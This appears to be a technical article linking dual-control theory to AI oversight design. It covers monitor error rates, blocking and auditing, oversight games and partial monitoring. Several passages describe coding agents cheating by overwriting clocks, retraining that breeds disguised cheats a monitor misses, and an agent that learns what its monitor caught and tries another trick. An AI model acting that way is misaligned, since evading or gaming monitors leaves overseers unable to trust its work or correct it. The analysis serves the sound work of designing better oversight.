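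In *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, Bar-Shalom (1985) calls passive controllers "feedback" controllers and active ones "closed-loop". An active controller needs only the probabilities of future readings, which the model supplies. Bar-Shalom writes that the best controller has to use both its current information and "what it knows about what it shall know".

Passive learning is enough for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem in the previous section, because no action changes how much can be learned from the readings. In *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, Jacobs and Patchell (1972) worked through two simple problems with exact solutions and concluded that control laws for problems outside the linear-quadratic-Gaussian class may need extra terms for caution and for probing.

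### Dividing the expected cost

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, turned these terms into numbers. For each possible current action, their method first computes a nominal future, the path the system would follow if every estimate were correct and no noise occurred. It then approximates the effect of small departures from that path, keeping terms up to second order. The expected cost of an action becomes a sum of three parts:

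J = J_D + J_C + J_P

The deterministic part, J_D, is the cost along the nominal path. The caution part, J_C, comes from the uncertainty that will exist when the action takes effect and from later noise. The action cannot remove this uncertainty, but it can change how much the uncertainty adds to the cost, as a large u did by multiplying the error in θ. The probing part, J_P, is a weighted sum of the variances that will remain after future measurements. Its weights are never negative, so the controller can lower J_P by choosing an action that makes those measurements more informative. The weights roughly measure the value of future information.

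In the corresponding division for the heating device, the deterministic part contains (mu − 1)², the caution part contains Pu², and the probing part contains the portion of the second-period cost that depends on P′. The deterministic part is smallest at u = 2, the caution part at u = 0, and the probing part when the action is as large as possible in either direction.

Caution and probing need not conflict. In one model of the US economy that Bar-Shalom examined, both lowered the recommended government spending below the certainty-equivalent level. He sorted problems by whether the deterministic, caution or probing part of the expected cost dominates. Caution dominated in that economic model, which had five uncertain parameters, so the controller could do little about its uncertainty in the time available. In a larger model built from the same data, the deterministic part dominated, and the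 certainty-equivalent action was close to the best one. Probing dominated in a guidance problem, where a controller had 20 steps to steer a system with six unknown parameters to a target, and only the final position mattered. The probing part made up about 80% of the expected cost, and in 20 simulated runs the dual controller reduced the cost by about 85% compared with certainty equivalence.

In the guidance problem, much of the uncertainty was ignorance about fixed parameters, which the controller could remove early enough to benefit. This answers Murray Wonham's objection, made about a decade earlier, that allowing for randomness in a feedback controller usually improves it only marginally, unless the disturbances are so large that the system is useless anyway. His view is plausible when the uncertainty is permanent. However, 20 runs is a small sample, and Bar-Shalom himself calls the classification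 fuzzy.

### Two simulation studies from 1976

Economists were interested in dual control because governments manage economies whose response to policy they know only roughly. Two papers in the same 1976 issue of a National Bureau of Economic Research journal compared dual controllers with simpler rules, and neither found that active learning always performed better.

Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a system with two control periods:

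x′ = ax + bu + c + v

The controller observed x perfectly and knew a and c, but had to learn b, the strength of its own action. It was penalised for both x's distance from zero and effort. For each of seven sets of constants, every rule was simulated 10,000 times, using the same random numbers across rules. A search over simulated penalties found the best possible first action. The passive cautious rule in the table allows for uncertainty about b but ignores future measurements.

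| Case | Certainty equivalence | Passive cautious rule | Dual controller | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated b of −0.5 | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| Same, with cheaper effort | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| Cheaper effort, estimated b of 0 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| Other constants, only the final state counts | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

Turn-off occurred in the case where the estimated b was 0. Certainty equivalence, the cautious rule and two more elaborate learning rules all chose a first action of zero and had the same cost of 24.10. The dual controller chose 2.40, above the optimum of 1.67, but still removed over 80% of the avoidable cost. In the first two cases the cautious rule was almost optimal even though it did not plan to gain information. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since an ordinary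 action already revealed something about b. In the last case the optimum was 0.85, but the dual controller chose only 0.08 because its approximation made the value of learning too low. The dual controller had the highest cost of any rule tested in that case.

Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, used a horizon of ten periods and a simpler dual rule suited to large economic models. The system had three unknown coefficients, and the controller began with estimates from only five earlier observations. Its goal was to keep the state near zero for nine periods and then bring it to a final target. Norman ran 100 simulations per case and, for a lower bound, included a controller that knew the coefficients.

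| Final target | Coefficients known | Certainty equivalence | Passive cautious rule | Dual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 31.98 | 46.53 | 18.72 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

As the final target rises, a mistake in the last period adds more to the loss, so early information becomes more valuable. With a target of 1,000, the dual rule's loss was within about 20% of that of the controller that knew the coefficients. With a target of 0, the information had little use and the dual rule did slightly worse than the cautious one. The cautious rule's loss was about twice that of certainty equivalence with a target of 100, and about half with a target of 1,000.

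Norman then kept the final target at 10 and made the system respond more strongly to actions and to its own past state, with both coefficients equal to 1. The cautious rule had an average cost of 15.1 and the dual rule 19.0. Norman repeated the experiment twice, and the averages over all the runs were 15.94 for the cautious rule and 20.54 for the dual rule, a difference too large to put down to chance. In one run the first estimate of the action's strength was 0.157, although the true value was 1. With an estimate that low, it seemed that only a large action would reveal anything, so the dual rule chose −8.1. This drove the state to −8.4, which the action in the next period had to correct. The dual rule's total cost was 47.7, against 12.4 for the cautious rule, which had chosen −0.98.

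Probing can therefore go wrong when the controller's model is poor, because the controller has to use that model to estimate the value of an experiment that would correct it. When Norman raised the final target to 1,000 in the same system, the dual rule was better again, at 2,737 against 10,225 in 20 runs. With that target, errors in the first period were small compared with the gain at the end.

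### Why exact solutions are usually out of reach

In principle, dynamic programming gives the optimal dual controller. It starts from the last period and works backwards, using the Bellman equation

V(belief now) = minimum over u of [expected cost now + expected V(next belief)]

For the heating device, the last period has the simple solution given above. One period earlier, the controller must average that solution over every possible reading for each action, then pick the best action. It must repeat this for every combination of m and P. Wang and colleagues note that even this model generally has no closed-form solution over several periods, so most published solutions are approximate, numerical or asymptotic.

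A computer can handle two belief variables on a grid, but larger problems can need many more. The guidance problem had three ordinary state variables and six unknown parameters. A Gaussian belief about these nine quantities needs 9 means and 45 variances and covariances, or 54 numbers. A grid with ten values for each number would contain 10⁵⁴ beliefs, and the computer would have to solve a minimisation at every one for each of the 20 steps. If the belief isn't Gaussian, 54 numbers may not be enough to describe it. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, calls the optimal problem computationally intractable, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) says the same of the general case.

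### Approximate dual controllers

Many practical designs start from a cautious controller and add some probing. Ritschel describes several ways to do this, and they behave differently on the heating device.

An engineer can set a minimum size for the action. With m = 0.1, a minimum of 0.5 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.80, compared with 0.99 without the minimum. Ritschel notes that such a limit does not prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance when it happens. The engineer can also add a test signal to the cautious action, either all the time or at chosen moments.

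Another approach adds a penalty for the uncertainty that will remain. The controller then minimises

(mu − 1)² + Pu² + 1 + ρP′

where ρ is a weight that the engineer chooses. With m = 0 and P = 1, the best action is still zero if ρ is 1 or less, but a weight of 4 makes +1 and −1 equally good. A penalty can therefore end turn-off, but it can also create several local minima, so the controller needs a numerical search.

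The form of the penalty matters. If the controller instead receives a bonus of ρP/P′, the ratio of old to new variance, the best action has a simple formula:

u = m/(m² + (1 − ρ)P)

This gives the cautious action when ρ = 0 and the certainty-equivalent action when ρ = 1. A weight of about 0.27 reproduces the two-period optimum of 0.51. But for any ρ below 1, the formula still gives zero when m = 0, so this bonus strengthens ordinary actions without preventing turn-off.

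Bar-Shalom and Tse's method derives the value of information from the later control problem, so the engineer does not have to choose a weight. It needs much more computation than certainty equivalence, though a complete run with six unknown parameters and 20 periods took only about 45 seconds on a 1970s computer. Their own simulations showed that the approximation can lead to too much or too little probing.

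Researchers are still developing both approaches. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* adds an exploration bonus to a standard linear-quadratic design. The paper notes that a nearly optimal controller for this problem does not generate enough information to identify the system, so the controller must explore deliberately. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) deals with systems whose best operating point is unknown. Its controller minimises the expected distance between the next output and that point. This distance splits into a term for reaching the current estimate of the best point and a term for the remaining uncertainty about it, so the objective has no separate exploration weight.

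Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, assigns no probabilities to the unknown parameters and designs for the worst case. He found an explicit solution for linear systems with one input, where the dynamics are known but the strength and direction of the input's effect are not. He concentrates on this effect because it can't be measured without using the input. Once there are enough data, his controller is certainty-equivalent. Until then, it may choose its action partly at random, which produces information without relying on a guess about the effect's direction.

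In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for the first three steps because the state was in a region where exploring was not worthwhile. An observer might mistake this delay for turn-off. Once exploring became worthwhile, the controller randomised its action for a single step, quickly learned the unknown parameters and continued without randomising. The explicit solution does not yet cover unknown dynamics or several inputs.

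### When a sensor is more accurate in some places

An action can also change what a controller learns by moving the system to a place where the sensor works better or worse. Corva studied this in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (July 2026). Active inference is an approach to building agents whose objective includes gaining information as well as reaching preferred outcomes. In linear-Gaussian models with additive control, the expected gain in information is the same for every action, so this part of the objective does not affect what the agent does. The boat in the previous section is in the same situation.

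Corva keeps the linear dynamics, the linear measurement and the Gaussian noise, and makes only the variance R of the sensor noise depend on the position x. In his example, the position has a variance of 2 before measurement, and R = 1 + x². If the agent stays at 0, R is 1 and the measurement lowers the variance to 0.67. If it moves to 2, R is 5 and the variance falls only to 1.43. The measurement yields about 0.55 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) if the agent stays and about 0.17 if it moves.

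He proves that, under mild conditions, no ordinary Kalman filter with noise variances fixed in advance can reproduce this agent's beliefs. With a single sensor reading, the expected information must also differ between some actions. With several readings, there are finely tuned exceptions in which one sensor improves exactly as much as another deteriorates, so the agent learns different things in different places but the same total amount.

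The proof applies to a standard approximation, which evaluates the noise at the agent's predicted position and keeps the belief Gaussian. Corva leaves open whether the exact belief, which is not Gaussian, has a dual effect in the strict sense. There is little doubt about the basic mechanism, since the sensor in Derpich and Yüksel that became noisy far from zero already had a dual effect.

For the heating device, learning always required a larger input than the cautious one. With Corva's sensor, whether control conflicts with measurement depends on where the target is. The sensor is most accurate at 0, so an agent whose target is 0 can stay on target and measure its position well, while an agent whose target is 2 has to accept a less accurate estimate of its position whenever it is on target.

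## What separation would require of AI oversight

A company that builds its monitor first and chooses its interventions afterwards is assuming that the interventions will leave the monitor intact, and that the monitor will provide whatever the choice of intervention requires. The full argument for working this way has five premises:

1. The monitor's error rates are the same under every intervention.
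2. The overseer sees outcomes whatever it does.
3. The monitor's score contains all that the choice of action needs.
4. Those who monitor and those who intervene share their information and aims.
5. The model does not choose its behaviour in response to the oversight.

If error rates are constant and outcomes are always visible, the overseer's actions have little influence on what it can learn. If the score is sufficient, the rule for acting needs no other input from the monitor. If the people involved share the same information and aims, they are equivalent to the single decision-maker in the standard theorems. If the model does not respond to oversight, its behavior does not depend on the monitor, just as the waves in the boat example do not depend on the boat's sensor.

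If all five premises hold, designing the monitor first does not reduce performance. If any of them fails, separate design may still be optimal, as it was for Derpich and Yüksel's boat with the crude sensor, but the argument no longer guarantees it.

### Constant error rates

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. In the simplest version, cheats and honest jobs each produce a typical range of scores, and the observer decides only how high a score must be to raise an alarm. This assumes that both ranges stay the same whatever the overseer does.

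Blocking one of the coding agent's answers satisfies this premise because it leaves the model unchanged. An intervention can also change how often the agent cheats without violating the premise, just as pushing the boat moved it without changing the error in its estimated position.

Retraining a model can change both how often it cheats and the monitor's error rates. Suppose, as before, that one job in ten contains a cheat and that the monitor flags 90% of cheats and 20% of honest jobs. After the overseer retrains the model, cheating falls to 5% of jobs, but the remaining cheats are subtler and the monitor flags only half of them. Out of 1,000 jobs, the monitor now flags 25 of the 50 cheats and 190 of the 950 honest jobs, or 215 in all. An overseer still using the old error rates would infer that about 2.1% of jobs contain a cheat. The true figure is 5%, and the number of missed cheats has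 risen from 10 to 25. To find the mistake, the overseer would have to measure the error rates again on tasks where it knows whether the model cheated.

### Visible outcomes

The boat's sensor gives a reading at every step, whatever the controller does. An overseer of the coding agent can come close to this by saving each blocked program and running it later in a sealed environment, with a clock that the program cannot overwrite. The overseer then learns whether the program was a cheat.

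This is much harder when the consequences depend on people or systems outside the test. If the agent is about to change a live database and the overseer stops it, nobody learns what the change would have done. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) includes this problem in its model of a person supervising an AI agent. Both the person and the agent see the outcome of an executed action, but a shutdown produces no observation for that round. An overseer who stops everything suspicious therefore gets no evidence that could correct a mistaken belief, just as the heating controller that chose an input of zero got none.

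### A sufficient score

If every cheat does the same harm and the overseer has only one possible response, the overseer needs only the probability of cheating from the monitor. Suppose a review always catches a cheat but incurs a loss of 5, while a missed cheat incurs a loss of 30. The overseer should then review any job whose probability of cheating is above one in six, whatever evidence that probability is based on.

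When the stakes differ between jobs, the monitor's score is not enough to decide whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose a flag raises the probability that an AI cheated by overwriting a clock to one in three. If the cheat would cause a loss of 3 units in a throwaway prototype, the expected loss is 1 unit, which is too small to justify a review. If the same cheat would cause a loss of 3,000 units in payment software, the expected loss is 1,000. If the overseer knows the stakes from the job description, the monitor's designers do not have to supply them.

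A score that does not show the cause of a problem is harder to make up for. A second attempt with clearer instructions may solve the problem if the agent misunderstood the first ones, but if the agent tends to cheat, a second attempt gives it another chance to cheat without being flagged. The score could be a probability of one in three in both cases, so it does not show whether a given intervention would help.

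### Shared information and aims

This premise holds when one engineer reads the transcript, sees the flag and decides what to do. Large organisations usually divide the work. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes layered oversight, in which people in different roles and at different organisational levels monitor individual decisions, review overall patterns or check legal compliance. The layers exist partly because people who take part in a system's decisions may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. But layers that protect independence can also leave people with different information. The coding agent's monitoring team may read its chain of thought while a release manager sees only the number of flags and may also have a deadline to meet.

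A difference in information is a problem even if everyone has the same aims. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed this with a problem that has only two controllers and two steps. One controller, here called the mover, sees the state x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁, at a cost. The other, here called the estimator, can act for free but sees only a noisy reading y of the shifted state, and must choose u₂ as close to that state as possible:

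x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + v

cost = k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

The state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the noise v is Gaussian with variance 1. Both controllers have the same expected cost to minimise. The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, so this problem differs from the LQG problem, where the best rules are linear, only in that information is split between the controllers.

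With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the lowest expected cost that linear rules can achieve is 0.96. Two pairs of rules achieve it. In one, the mover shrinks x₀ to about 4% of its size, which leaves little for the estimator to estimate. In the other, the mover leaves x₀ at about 96% of its size, and the estimator estimates the result despite the noise.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the mover shifts the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The estimator then only has to distinguish two values ten units apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes it confuse them. The total cost is about 0.404. Estimation errors contribute less than 0.0001 of that, and the mover's shifts account for the rest.

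The mover's action therefore changes the state and also lets the estimator infer where the state is. Someone who designed the estimator without knowing the mover's rule would have no reason to expect values of +5 and −5. A monitoring team can signal in a similar way. If it knows the release manager ignores any score below 0.5, it may report 0.6 for a worrying job it would otherwise score at 0.4. A manager who knows the team does this can interpret the score correctly, but one who takes it literally will overestimate the risk.

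Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue from existing results that the core difficulty remains even when the controllers can communicate with each other. They also show that rules which round the state to a few values can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor when the noise is bounded or when an adversary chooses the disturbance. Witsenhausen pointed out that real communication links have delays, noise and running costs, so deciding what to communicate becomes part of the control problem. He also noted that a single controller with limited memory has the same problem. A monitor that reads only the end of a long transcript may have it too.

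In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (October 2026) determined exactly when non-linear rules outperform linear ones. If σ is at most half the standard deviation of the sensor noise, linear rules are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k reaches a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the k of 0.2 in the example. Non-linear signalling therefore doesn't help when the mover knows little that the estimator doesn't, or when shifting the state is heavily penalised. Even then, the estimator's best rule depends on how much the mover shrinks the state, so the designers of the two still have to coordinate.

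Split information does not always rule out separate design. In the problem that Rabi and colleagues studied, a separated design can be optimal even though the encoder has more information than the controller. But their encoder knows the controller's rules in advance, and a monitoring team may not know the rules for intervention.

### A model that does not respond

A model with fixed parameters, no memory between jobs and no information about its monitor cannot adapt to the monitor. But a model can learn about its monitor within a single conversation. If the overseer blocks the coding agent for overwriting the clock and asks it to try again, the agent can infer what the monitor caught and try a different trick.

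Economists encountered a similar problem with monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (as quoted by Takeda and Ueda).

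*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the remark, describes it as a humorous line based on limited observation. Some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and property crash of 1973 and 1974, but remarkably, the measures chosen as targets seemed to break down most. Part of this could have happened even if nobody had reacted to the targets, because a measure with the best record so far probably owes some of that record to luck. The same applies to a monitor that developers choose because it did best on a set of test transcripts.

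The account also gives an explanation that does involve a reaction. When a government changes its method of control, people have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. The economist Robert Lucas had made a similar criticism of economic models. The authorities also have an incentive to overlook manipulation, since they want to report success. A developer that has promised a low rate of flags could be tempted in the same way.

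### The oversight games

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats the AI agent as a player that responds to its overseer. It adds a simple interface to a pretrained agent whose parameters stay fixed. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The AI player chooses whether to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, and at the same time the human player chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

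Their main theorem concerns games in which a change of strategy by one player changes that player's payoff and a common quantity by exactly the same amount. In such games, if the human also has no separate reason to want more requests, any switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. This is true by definition when both players have the same reward, but less obvious when their rewards differ.

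Overman and Bayati also consider players who each have a private extra reward of at most κ per step. When a switch to playing benefits the AI, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ = 0.99, as in their grid experiment, a private reward of only 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in that experiment was 50, so the guarantee becomes weak even when the players' aims differ only slightly.

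The experiment used an agent that had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers placed lava in its way. The human player could recognise danger but could only replace the proposed action with a random safe one. With a shared reward, the players learned to ask and oversee near the lava. Unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and asking or overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. Overman and Bayati then tested 144 tool-use scenarios, in which the players again learned to coordinate at risky steps. Language models played both the agent and the human in these scenarios, so it is unclear how well real overseers would do.

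Tong keeps the same moves but gives each player private information. The AI knows whether its proposal is safe, and the human knows how much each outcome matters to her. In one example, a coding agent proposes to rewrite a login module for a chief executive with no technical background, and discovers a hidden fault that the change would expose. The change is worth 430 to her if it is safe and −840 if it is not, and she puts the probability of a fault at 0.3. Her expected payoff is

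0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

so she would approve the change even if the agent asked. Asking costs 100 and would achieve nothing, so the agent goes ahead and the harm occurs.

Suppose instead that both know the agent asks only when it has found a fault. A request then makes the executive certain there is a fault, and she stops the change. This convention raises the pair's expected payoff by 96, allowing for the agent's uncertainty about her priorities. The request itself reduces the payoff but conveys private information, much like the mover's shift to +5 or −5. Designing the executive's rule for intervening without knowing when the agent asks would lose this benefit.

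Over several rounds, requests and outcomes also change what the players later believe, so Tong notes that the rounds do not separate except when there is only one. An agent may benefit from asking even when the human will approve the action anyway, because the request makes her more likely to intervene in the next round.

An agent's response to oversight can thus be helpful if the agent largely shares the overseer's aims. Both games mainly cover that case, and neither lets the human override an agent that chooses to play. An agent that gained from a harmful action would play rather than ask. The pretrained model also stays fixed in both games, so they do not cover interventions that change the model.

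### Six interventions compared

The table shows which premises each of six interventions on the coding agent could break. "Yes" means the intervention can cause the problem, though it may be negligible in a particular case.

| Intervention | 1. Changes error rates? | 2. Hides outcomes? | 3. Needs more than the score? | 4. Divides information or aims? | 5. Leads the model to adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
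| Block an answer | No | Yes, unless someone tests the blocked program | Yes, if the stakes differ | No, if blocking is automatic | Only if the agent can try again or remembers |
| Hand over to a programmer | No | Yes, for the agent's own answer | Yes, the programmer's skill matters | Yes, if the programmer sees only the flag | Only if the agent remembers |
| Roll back to a saved copy | Yes, if the copies differ | Yes, for the abandoned copy | Yes, the score does not show when the fault began | Yes, if another team decides | Yes, if developers repeat it until the flags stop |
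| Discard the model | Yes, for its replacement | Yes, permanently | Yes, one job reveals little about the whole model | Yes, if managers see only a summary | Yes, if flags decide which models survive |
| Retrain on outputs | Yes, the reasoning may change too | No | Yes, the score does not locate the flaw in the reward | Yes, if trainers see only rewards | Yes, towards whatever the output check misses |
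| Retrain on the monitor's score | Yes, directly | No | Yes, a low score may mean honesty or disguise | Yes, if trainers mainly want fewer flags | Yes, towards whatever the monitor misses |

Rolling back or discarding a model does not train it against the monitor. But if a developer keeps discarding models until one passes, the monitor's mistakes influence which model the developer keeps. A single rollback to a copy on which the developer has already tested the monitor carries much less risk.

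### Where the analogy with control theory breaks

Actions can ruin a measurement in control theory too. When the boat had the sensor y = (1 + u)x + v, an action of −1 removed the signal. The engineer could see this from the formula before choosing the action. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a round of training will change a monitor's error rates on a language model, so developers have to measure the effect afterwards.

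A more basic difference is that training an AI on a monitor's score can select for behaviour that the monitor misreads. Controlling a physical plant does not have this effect. The waves, for example, do not become larger where the boat's sensor is weak. Worst-case designs, such as Rantzer's dual controller, allow for unfavourable conditions, but the controller's use of its estimates does not create new conditions that the sensor cannot detect.

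Suppose the coding agent makes 100 attempts at a job: 20 honest solutions, 60 open cheats and 20 disguised cheats. The monitor flags 90% of the open cheats, 10% of the disguised ones and none of the honest solutions, so it catches 56 of the 80 cheats, or 70%. The overseer rewards the 44 unflagged attempts, which are 20 honest solutions, 6 open cheats and 18 disguised ones. Real training is less exact, but suppose the retrained model produces the three types in those proportions. Cheating falls from 80% of attempts to 55%, but three-quarters of the cheats are now disguised, so the monitor catches only 30% of all cheats. Per 100 attempts, it misses 38 cheats instead of 24, although it detects each type at the same rate as before.

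*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts the engineering idea of control as a feedback loop of monitoring and intervention, and calls for new techniques to control very powerful systems that may actively undermine the attempt. In the example above, the model can undermine control without intending to or even knowing that a monitor exists. If it produces some disguised cheats by chance, the reward makes them more common. Keeping the monitor secret could prevent a deliberate response but not this selection, because the monitor's judgements still reach the model through the reward.

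## Blocking and handing over when the model does not change

Designing monitoring and intervention separately can fail for two reasons, even if the overseer never retrains the model and the model has no reason to hide anything. First, blocking an action removes the evidence of whether it would have caused harm. Second, a monitor can estimate a risk correctly without showing whether the available intervention would reduce it. Both problems matter in everyday use because many coding agents now work under an automatic reviewer that can block their actions. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that such a reviewer would become the default on several subscription plans.

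### What a block conceals

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions. The monitor flags 500, and the overseer blocks them all. Of the 9,500 actions that go ahead, 20 are harmful. If all the blocked actions were harmful, the monitor caught 500 of 520 harmful actions, or 96%, with no false alarms. If all the blocked actions were harmless, it caught none of the 20 harmful actions and blocked 5% of the harmless ones. The overseer's records look the same in both cases. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for commercial agents, warns that the rates of allowing and blocking are not estimates of error rates. Estimating error rates requires examples with known labels or a sample that someone has judged independently.

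The overseer can create such a sample by picking 50 of the 500 blocked actions at random and running them in a safe copy of the system. If 10 of them prove harmful, the estimated precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 20%, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points. Each action in the sample stands for ten blocked ones, so the overseer can estimate that 100 of the 500 were harmful. The monitor then caught about 100 of 120 harmful actions (83%) and blocked about 400 of 9,880 harmless ones (4%). The sample has to be random. If the overseer ran only the blocked actions that looked most innocent, the monitor would seem worse than it is.

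Missing outcomes do more damage if developers also use the records to improve the monitor. Suppose the overseer blocks everything with an estimated risk above 50%. If the monitor assigns a risk of 10% to a kind of action that is harmful 60% of the time, the actions go ahead, the harm appears and developers can correct the estimate. If it assigns 60% to a kind that is harmful 10% of the time, the overseer blocks every action of that kind, so developers never see the outcomes that would correct the estimate and the excessive alarms persist.

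*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses this problem for a fast predictor that decides which actions an AI system carries out. It proposes auditing a random sample of the suppressed actions, at a rate that does not depend on the predictor's scores. Randomising the predictor's choices among the actions it considers acceptable would not help, because the suppressed actions would still have no chance of running. It is not yet known how high the audit rate must be while the predictor and the mix of actions keep changing.

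Companies have found labels in other ways. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent. In an illustrative 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Finding a safer path shows that the agent could continue without the blocked action, but not what that action would have done. Trębacz and colleagues measured false alarms on actions that users had approved, of which the reviewer accepted 99.1%, and missed dangers on partly synthetic cases.

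Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the reviewer missed 17%. Each of these 52 had either been denied by an employee or flagged by someone afterwards. With so few cases, the standard error of the miss rate is about 5 percentage points.

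Human decisions are also unreliable labels. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command in a routine permission prompt. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless, so some of a reviewer's apparent false alarms may be correct.

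### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied this kind of feedback since 1992 under the name *apple tasting*. In the standard model of learning from a series of trials, a learner accepts or rejects each item and is then told the right answer. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, changed the model so that the learner is told the answer only after accepting. A longer version, *Apple tasting*, was published in 2000. The name comes from inspecting apples by tasting them, which gives the inspector no information about the ones thrown away. For an overseer who sees the outcomes of allowed actions, allowing an action is like tasting an apple.

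Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Apple Tasting* how many mistakes this causes when some rule in a known set is always right. Over T trials, the expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T, or grows like T. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow like T.

The √T comes from a compromise between testing too much and testing too little. Suppose the overseer's rule blocks every action of a certain kind. One harmless example would show that the rule is wrong, but harmful examples never prove that it is right for the next action. The overseer lets through a random fraction p of these actions. If the rule is right, about pT harmful actions get through over T trials. If it is wrong, the overseer blocks about 1/p harmless actions before finding out. The sum

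pT + 1/p

is smallest when p = 1/√T. For 10,000 actions, the overseer should let through 1%, and the two terms are 100 each. With full feedback, the overseer would discover the error at the first harmless action. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* later showed that the learner does not need to randomise. For every learnable set of rules, it gives a deterministic method whose mistakes grow no faster than √(T log T).

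### Partial monitoring

An overseer with a safe copy can learn about an action without letting it cause harm, but the test itself adds to its loss. Partial monitoring is a general theory of such choices. In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) describe each problem with two tables. For every combination of action and outcome, one table gives the learner's loss and the other gives what the learner observes. The learner, here the overseer, knows both tables but never sees the loss. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. The outcomes are assumed not to depend on what the learner does, which is reasonable for a frozen model with no memory of earlier blocks.

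*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates the theory with a spam filter that can answer "don't know" for a fee. The same numbers can apply to an overseer who faces a series of actions that the monitor can't tell apart. Suppose harm from an allowed action, such as a data leak, goes unnoticed, and an audit costs c.

| Choice | Loss if the action is harmful | Loss if it is harmless | What the overseer learns |
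|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Block | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Audit | c | c | Whether the action was harmful |

How fast regret grows depends on the price of an audit. The third column gives the regret after a million actions, ignoring constant factors.

| Price of an audit | Growth of regret | After 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | Zero | 0 |
| c above 0 and up to ½ | √T, up to logarithmic factors | 1,000 |
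| c above ½ | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No audit available | T | 1,000,000 |

The boundary is at ½ because allowing and blocking each have an expected loss of ½ when half the actions are harmful, which makes them hardest to choose between. If the harmful share is slightly higher, at ½ + ε, blocking is better than allowing by 2ε per action, and detecting this takes about 1/ε² audits. An overseer who never detects it could lose up to 2εT more over T actions than one who always blocks.

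If c = ½, each audit adds only ε more loss than blocking, so the total loss from learning is about 1/ε. The worst ε for the overseer is the one at which this loss about equals the loss from not learning, since a larger ε is quicker to detect and a smaller one matters less. That ε is about 1/√T, which gives a regret of about √T. If c = 0.7, each audit adds at least 0.2 more loss than blocking, however small ε is. The total loss from learning is then about 0.2/ε², the worst ε is about 1/T^(1/3), and the regret is about T^(2/3).

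In general, regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the overseer can compare two competing choices by using only choices that are nearly as good. Bartók and colleagues call this *local observability*. If the overseer needs a clearly worse choice to compare them, the problem has only *global observability*, and regret grows like T^(2/3). *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes the difference as a constant loss in each round spent gaining information, instead of a loss that shrinks with the remaining uncertainty. If no combination of choices allows the comparison, regret grows like T. If one choice is always at least as good as the others, the overseer has nothing to learn and regret is zero. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that these four rates cover all finite problems of this type.

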